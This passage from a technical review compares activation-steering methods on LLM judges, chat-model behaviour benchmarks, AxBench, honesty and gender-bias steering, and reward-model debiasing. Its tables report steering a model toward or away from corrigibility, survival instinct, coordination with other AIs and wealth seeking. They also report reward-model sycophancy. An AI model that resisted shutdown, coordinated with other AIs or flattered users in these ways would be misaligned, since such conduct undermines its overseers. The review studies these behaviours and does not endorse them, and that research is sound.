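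In the late layers, PCA's α was often two to three times the median's. This is puzzling because the two directions had a cosine of 0.93 at layer 25, and directions that close should reach the limits at similar strengths. The directions may diverge between layers 25 and 31, or the search may have stopped too soon for the median. Cosines at layer 31 would help decide between these explanations, but Xu and colleagues do not report them.

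Strengths from different layers are not comparable either. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation length grows exponentially with depth in every model it tested. A push of 5 at layer 7 could therefore be larger, relative to the activation, than a push of 20 at layer 31. Raj avoids this problem by reporting the length of the push divided by the average activation length at that layer.

Steering at the last layer also works differently. After it, the model only rescales the activation and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row for each token. Let u_k be the row for the score k, with the fixed weights of the rescaling step included. The judge prints the score with the largest

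u_k·h + α u_k·v

because the rescaling divides every score's total by the same number. The second term does not depend on the answer. A vector added at this layer therefore gives each possible score a fixed bonus, the same for every answer, and cannot change how the model processed the answer itself.

Suppose the judge prints the score with the highest total, and the totals for 3, 5 and 7 are 0, 5 and 9 for one answer and 3, 6 and 4 for another. The judge prints 7 for the first answer and 5 for the second. Adding bonuses of 9, 5 and 0 makes the totals 9, 10 and 9 for the first answer and 12, 11 and 4 for the second, so the judge prints 5 and 3. Both scores fall by two points and their order stays the same. Doubling the bonuses makes the totals 18, 15 and 9 for the first answer and 21, 16 and 4 for the second, so the judge prints 3 for both. Taimeskhanov and colleagues treat output that no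 longer depends on the prompt as a sign that the steering strength is too high.

PCA's large shifts could thus come mostly from bonuses for low numbers. Results from other tasks support treating the last layer separately. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering Llama-3.1-8B at most layers changed the final activation similarly, but steering at the last layer changed it differently. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models towards calling a particular tool. At the layers where the tools separated well, the mean difference worked better than directions taken directly from the output matrix, but near the output it worked worse.

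Xu and colleagues could run the same control for judges by subtracting the average output row for high scores from the average row for low scores and adding the result at layer 31. If this moved the scores as far as PCA did for the same ρ, bias would not be needed to explain the PCA vector's advantage at that layer. The substitution test suggests that PCA's vectors contain more than this difference between output rows, but it does not measure how much more.

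Reversing the scale would be another check. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random ones using several encodings of the answers. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original encoding and zero with the reversed one. One could likewise tell the judge that 1 is the best score and 10 the worst. A vector that represents a low opinion of the answer should then raise the number, while a vector that favours small numbers should still lower it.

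### A comparison that would isolate the estimator

A test of the estimator's effect alone would have to hold everything else fixed. All the estimators should learn from the same contrast pairs, without the extra distance rule that Xu and colleagues applied to the classifier's examples. The test should also include the plain mean, because they never steered with it.

Steering should then use the same layer for every estimator. Xenos and colleagues come close to this by fixing one layer for each model, such as layer 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, but one of the methods they compare changes activations at several layers. A single layer could happen to favour one estimator, so it would be better to repeat the comparison at several layers and report layer 31 separately.

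At each layer, the researcher would compare ρ and the valid-output rate at shifts that all the estimators can reach. These might be half a point for the revision cue and one and a half points for the author's identity. The comparison would then not depend on each estimator's limits, so an early stop in the search would no longer affect it.

Resampling the training questions would show which differences are reliable. For each resample, one would re-estimate all the directions and steer the same test answers. One would then report the difference in ρ between two estimators at the same shift, with an interval. Raj computes his intervals from 10,000 paired resamples of the test examples, which captures the variation between test questions but not the variation in the vector itself. Both kinds of variation matter here, because the median and PCA could react differently to a few unusual pairs.

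The steering results that compare the estimators all come from one judge. Xu and colleagues also had access to the activations of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, so the same test could run on those two models without new data.

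## Comparisons on other tasks and in free text

PCA moved the judge's scores the most, but in two broader comparisons the mean difference generally steered better than PCA or a linear classifier. Im and Li tested seven behaviours in a chat model, and Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in two models. Neither study included the geometric median.

### Seven behaviours in a chat model

Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13. Each test question had two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. For each method, they used validation questions to choose a multiplier for the steering vector, then measured the average probability of the target answer on test questions. The table gives this probability in percent, first with the vector added and then with it subtracted.

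| Behaviour | Mean difference | Classifier | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 / 13.9 | 41.7 / 21.3 | 46.7 / 24.3 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 / 24.3 | 79.5 / 37.1 | 64.3 / 51.5 |
| One-boxing | 65.1 / 31.9 | 54.0 / 36.8 | 50.8 / 41.3 |
| Refusal | 87.5 / 23.3 | 79.2 / 48.7 | 64.5 / 63.0 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 / 14.4 | 40.3 / 17.6 | 36.2 / 32.6 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 / 22.1 | 43.1 / 34.5 | 54.5 / 33.7 |
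| Wealth seeking | 63.8 / 28.2 | 55.8 / 35.9 | 53.7 / 44.2 |

(One-boxing is taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor that has already guessed the player's choice.)

The mean difference had the largest effect for all seven behaviours, both when added and when subtracted. The average gap between adding and subtracting was 49 points for the mean difference, 23 for the classifier and 11 for PCA.

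Im and Li probably used only about 50 test questions per behaviour, since all the accuracies they report are even-numbered percentages. With 50 questions, the mean difference's lead over the classifier on corrigibility, 90% to 82%, would amount to four questions. Its lead on self-awareness, 80% to 36%, would amount to 22, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The classifier's vector did better than the mean difference on questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. On these questions, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 7 points (one-boxing) to 53 points (survival instinct). Adding the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12 points for every behaviour.

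These losses are hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. On corrigibility, the already-correct answers lost 44 points, so their average probability after steering was at most 56%. The overall average could reach 85.7% only if the unsteered model got no more than about a third of the test questions right. But the PCA vectors had little effect, and accuracy with them was between 62% and 68%, so the unsteered model probably got well over half right. Perhaps Im and Li used a different multiplier for the separate analysis.

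### Length or direction?

PCA could move an activation by at most 3 units in these tests, so some of the differences in the table could come from vector length rather than direction.

The refusal results fit this explanation for PCA, since adding its vector gave almost the same probability as subtracting it. Im and Li also tried PCA on the raw activations. When they added the vectors, the results from the two versions of PCA never differed by more than half a point, as one would expect if neither had much effect.

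The answer letter could produce the same pattern. If both versions of PCA found the direction that separates A from B, adding it would make A more likely on every question. This would help when A is the target and hurt when B is, so the average would hardly change. Reporting results separately for the two kinds of question would show which explanation is right. For corrigibility, length cannot be the whole problem, because the two groups of activations overlapped along the PCA vector, and lengthening the vector would not separate them.

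The classifier had more room, because its vector was as long as the standard deviation of the activations along it. Suppose the two groups are equally large and their means are a distance D apart along the classifier direction. If the standard deviation covers both groups together, then

standard deviation = √(variance within the groups + D²/4) ≥ D/2

so at a multiplier of 3 the push was at least 1.5D. That is enough to carry an average activation from one group past the mean of the other, as measured along the classifier direction.

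But D is only the part of the mean difference that lies along the classifier direction. If the cosine between them is 0.6, D is 0.6 times the length of the mean difference, and the guaranteed push is 0.9 times that length. The mean difference could push by up to three times its own length. If validation often chose a multiplier of 3 for the classifier, the limit probably kept the classifier's push too small.

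### The same behaviours in free text

For free text, Im and Li built new contrast pairs with a full answer instead of a letter after each question. GPT-4 then scored the steered model's answers from 0 to 10 for the target behaviour. The table gives the score with the vector added and then with it subtracted.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | Classifier | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.46 | 0.24 / 0.20 |
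| Corrigibility | 7.04 / 4.76 | 7.82 / 0.24 | 5.16 / 5.32 |
| One-boxing | 8.24 / 5.58 | 7.39 / 7.30 | 7.50 / 7.96 |
| Refusal | 10 / 9.6 | 10 / 10 | 4.54 / 4.58 |
| Self-awareness | 9.16 / 8.40 | 9.00 / 9.00 | 9.00 / 9.00 |
| Survival instinct | 5.30 / 4.41 | 5.98 / 4.52 | 5.40 / 5.26 |
| Wealth seeking | 8.90 / 8.46 | 9.38 / 6.86 | 8.94 / 8.82 |

(For survival instinct and wealth seeking, a high score means accepting shutdown and having no interest in wealth.)

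Im and Li compare methods by the difference between the two scores. On this measure, the mean-difference method did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. The classifier's average score difference was larger, 1.65 against 1.09, mostly because of corrigibility.

This measure can rank a method best even when subtracting its vector fails to reduce the behavior. On refusal, the mean difference ranks best because its scores differ by 0.4, but the model refused almost everything whether Im and Li added or subtracted the vector. PCA's scores of about 4.5 are probably close to the unsteered model's. If so, subtracting the mean-difference vector roughly doubled the refusal score, when it should have lowered it.

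The multiplier was always 1 or −1 in this test, so the confound with vector length is worse than in the multiple-choice test. PCA moved each activation by exactly one unit and hardly changed any score. The answer letter cannot explain this result, because these pairs had no letters. The scores measure only the target behaviour, so they do not show whether a vector made the text less fluent or relevant.

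### What AxBench measured

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, AxBench, to score the concept and the quality of the text together. A language model gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets 0, and so does one that repeats the concept endlessly and ignores the instruction. A low average therefore does not show whether a vector was too weak or too destructive.

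| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, earlier layers | Steering, later layers | Steering, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.239 |
| PCA on random differences | 0.712 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.127 |
| PCA on activations with the concept | 0.652 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

The steering columns average scores over the two models, using layers 10 and 20 in the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 in the larger. The mean difference's score fell by nearly half at the later layers, while the classifier's stayed about the same.

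Vector length is less of a confound here because Wu and colleagues scaled every vector to length one, then multiplied it by the largest activation found along it and by one of 14 factors. They used five instructions to choose the factor for each concept and five others to test it. With every method, the model followed instructions less well as the factor increased. At the earlier layers, increasing the factor first strengthened the concept and then weakened it.

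The benchmark does not test PCA on contrast pairs well, however, because neither version of PCA used them. One version used only activations from texts that contain the concept and subtracted their mean, so it found how those texts differ from one another. The other used differences between randomly chosen activations. Before these differences are scaled to length one, their second moment is twice the covariance of all the activations, so this version is close to PCA on the raw activations.

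The training data may also have hurt the classifier. Each concept had 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it, on different instructions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the model to be steered wrote the others. A classifier could tell many of them apart by GPT-4o-mini's writing style, and adding that style to an activation would not add the concept. The mean difference also includes this difference in style, but it does not give features extra weight for separating the groups reliably.

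In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) re-examined sparse autoencoders, whose features had scored only 0.165 in the original benchmark. They matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each feature. For several forums, the features then steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, though prompting still did better.

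Jørgensen and Hansen did not retest the mean difference, PCA or the classifier. But prompting scores rose as well, perhaps because the new concepts were simpler, so benchmark scores depend heavily on the choice of concepts. They also found that the language model used for grading gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that clearly contained the intended topic.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

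Herbster and colleagues disagree with the benchmark's conclusion that steering works poorly, and attribute its results largely to the training data and the choice of layer. They steered models with deceptive or dismissive system prompts back towards honesty or compassion. Two of their three methods change only tokens on the wrong side of the classifier's threshold, m.

A token with activation h has position p = v·h along the classifier's unit direction v. The target method moves every token with p below the boundary m to the same position, μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest or compassionate examples along v. Mirroring moves each of these tokens by 2α(m − p), which reflects it across the boundary when α = 1. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.

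For each method, they chose the layer and strength with the best trait score among those that kept coherence to at least 90% of its normal level. A language model graded trait and coherence from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B and how many percentage points steering lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Trait | Method | Trait score | Coherence | Loss on MMLU |
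|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No steering, deceptive prompt | 24 | 94 | – |
| | Uniform | 75 | 89 | 13 |
| | Target | 77 | 87 | 16 |
| | Mirroring | 62 | 89 | 3 |
| Compassion | No steering, dismissive prompt | 25 | 88 | – |
| | Uniform | 78 | 87 | 7 |
| | Target | 75 | 91 | 4 |
| | Mirroring | 71 | 95 | 0.1 |

The coherence score doesn't capture most of the damage from steering, because a model can still write fluent sentences after losing some of its ability to answer questions. Under honesty steering, the three methods are within two points of one another on coherence, but the model's exam score falls by 3 to 16 points depending on the method.

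Mirroring preserved exam performance best, but it also restored the least of each trait. Part of its advantage may come from weaker steering, as with the geometric median in the judges. But in the second model, Qwen3.6-27B, mirroring had the highest compassion score of the three methods (78, against 77 for the target method and 71 for uniform steering), so it does not always give up some of the trait to preserve performance.

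The target method lost 16 points because the threshold was in the wrong place for ordinary text. Herbster and colleagues had set it between honest and dishonest answers, and in Llama many tokens of neutral text fell on the dishonest side. The method moved all of these tokens a long way. For example, if the threshold is 7 and the target is 12, a neutral token at 6.9 moves by 5.1, whereas mirroring with α = 1 moves it by only 0.2.

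Uniform steering also caused more repetition in long conversations. Under compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns, while it stayed stable with mirroring. (The sequences are strictly of tokens, so some are shorter than four words.)

For compassion, the classifier direction nearly coincided with the mean difference, so the mean difference would probably have given similar results there.

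### Weighting examples by the model's output

Xu and colleagues' estimators use a judge's scores only to decide which pairs to include. Cyberey and colleagues also use the output to decide how much each example counts. They asked eight models to name the gender that a sentence suggests, and for each prompt computed

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

from the probabilities of the next token. Prompts with s above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 the male group, and the rest are neutral. For each gender, they subtract the average neutral activation h₀ from every activation and average the results, with the size of s as the weight. They then scale the two averages to length one and subtract one from the other.

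A prompt with s = 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one with s = 0.1. Without the scaling, h₀ would cancel in the subtraction and the neutral prompts would have no effect. If the two sides have equal total weight and their averages have the same length, the result points along the covariance between the activations and s. This is the pattern described by Haufe and colleagues, with the model's own output in place of a brain signal.

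The same idea could apply to a judge. If one contrast pair has the difference vector (4, 0) and lost six points, and another has (0, 4) and lost two, the plain mean of the vectors is (2, 2). Weighting each vector by the points lost gives (3, 1), which is closer to the shift that affected the score more.

Cyberey and colleagues tested the vectors by removing each activation's component along them. The bias score below is the root mean square of s, and r is the correlation between s and an activation's position along the vector.

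| Model | Bias before | Plain mean: r | Bias after | Weighted mean: r | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
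| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The weighted mean tracked the output better in six models and tied in two. It also left less bias in six, tied in one and did slightly worse in Ministral-8B. Cyberey and colleagues chose the layer separately for each method, which may explain some of this improvement. The weighting made little or no difference in Qwen-1.8B and Granite, the two models where both methods used the same layer.

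They then tried the weighted vector from Qwen-1.8B on a different task, filling in a missing pronoun. Positions along the vector still had a correlation of 0.82 with the bias, but nearly all of them were on the female side, even for sentences where the model preferred a male pronoun, so the zero point had not transferred. Removing the component therefore undercorrected the male bias. More of the biases came close to zero when they first subtracted the average activation of some of the new sentences and steered somewhat harder. Herbster and colleagues' honesty threshold failed similarly on neutral text.

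### Removing bias from reward models

A reward model is similar to an AI judge. It gives an answer a single number, which developers use to train chatbots towards answers that people prefer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five reward models and tried to remove them with mean differences.

They estimated each direction from last-token activations in the final layer. For length, they subtracted the average activation for concise, correct solutions to school arithmetic problems from the average for wordier versions of the same solutions. For uncertainty, they compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with versions that stated the same answers directly. They scaled each difference to a unit vector v and removed each activation's component along v. To remove several biases at once, they first made the directions perpendicular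 to one another.

The final step from activation to reward is usually linear, so the reward is u·h plus a constant, for some fixed vector u. After the removal, it becomes

u·h − (v·h)(u·v)

plus the same constant. The correction is larger for answers that contain more of the biased feature, so it can change their order. Adding a fixed vector αv at this point would instead change every reward by α(u·v) and leave the order exactly as it was.

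This calculation also gives a reason to prefer the mean difference for removing a bias. Removing the mean difference μ makes the average reward gap between the two versions exactly zero on the pairs used to estimate it, because no part of μ remains. Removing a classifier direction that has a cosine of 0.6 with μ leaves a shift 0.8 times as long as μ. How much this remaining shift affects the reward depends on u.

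Removing the directions hardly changed average accuracy on RewardBench2, which tests whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones. The five models averaged 70.1% before any removal, 69.3% after Fein and colleagues removed the length direction, 69.3% for answer position, 70.1% for uncertainty and 69.3% for all three together. However, the accompanying statistical test rules out only losses of more than five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so the evidence that removal preserves accuracy is much weaker than the small observed losses suggest.

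The removal reduced the targeted biases. In an older model that favoured long answers, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In a test closer to actual use, the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each arithmetic problem. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

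Sycophancy was harder to remove. On questions they otherwise got right, the reward models preferred a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when a user suggested it. Removing a direction for agreement made them agree less with mistaken users, but it also made them agree less with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. Agreement with the user seems to share a direction with information that the reward models need.

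The effect also depended on how much was removed. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer high stated confidence when an answer is correct. In one model, removing the full component along the confidence directions raised the relevant correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing 1.5 times the component reduced it to 0.01. In another model, removing half the component raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, while removing all of it lowered the correlation to 0.10.

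### Why the judge results differ

The disagreement about PCA is partly a disagreement about what to call PCA.

| Study | Input to PCA | Longest push | PCA's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Difference vectors, mean perhaps subtracted | Set by limits on ranking and valid outputs | Largest of three |
| Im and Li | Difference vectors, mean probably subtracted | 3 | Smallest on average in multiple choice |
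| Wu and colleagues | Activations with the concept, mean subtracted | A multiple of the largest activation along the vector | Slightly above the classifier |

In the judges, PCA's vector had a cosine of 0.94 with the mean difference at layer 25, so PCA's success there is compatible with the mean difference's success elsewhere. Xu and colleagues selected pairs with large drops in score, which probably made the shared shift larger relative to the other variation. In Im and Li's corrigibility data, by contrast, PCA's vector was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated the groups.

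This does not explain why the geometric median, which was even closer to the mean difference, changed the judge's scores the least. The mean difference's success elsewhere makes it more plausible that the median's small effect was due to the layers and the strength search rather than its direction. But those results come from other models and tasks.

The classifier's results vary with the task. It ranked between the other two estimators on the judges, scored lowest of the estimators compared here on AxBench, and had the largest effect on three behaviours in Im and Li's free-text test. A judge outputs only one number, but an AxBench answer can run to 128 tokens, and slight disturbances to each token can add up and make the text repetitive or irrelevant. The data also differ, since the judges' classifiers compared the same answers with and without a cue, apart from the selection, while AxBench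 compared texts by different writers on different instructions.

The results are closer for undoing a bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model used for most of the judge results, Cyberey and colleagues' weighted mean removed about half of the gender bias and the plain mean about 8%. Subtracting vectors from the judge's activations removed 41% to 62% of the shift in scores. The two measures differ, and the judge experiment's task was easier because it corrected only answers already known to be biased. The losses Im and Li found on questions the model already answered correctly suggest that subtracting a fixed vector could harm the judge's other answers.

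The studies also define preserving a ranking differently. Xu and colleagues compare the steered ranking with the judge's own earlier ranking, so every change to the order of unaltered answers counts as damage. Fein and colleagues compare it with the correct order, so a change can be an improvement. *RankSteer* (Wang, Chen and Verberne, 2026) used steering to bring rankings closer to the correct order. It asked language models whether a document was relevant to a search query and ranked documents by how strongly the model answered "yes". It then rescaled each activation's components along two directions. The first was the difference between the output rows for "Yes" and "No". The second was the mean difference in activations between relevant and irrelevant documents, with its component along the first direction removed.

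With Llama-3.1-8B, this steering improved one existing ranking method on all nine test collections and another on seven of them. Wang and colleagues tuned the steering strengths on labelled queries, and the size of the change depended on the document. A judge steered this way could rank answers more accurately even if its new scores had a lower correlation (ρ) with its original ones.
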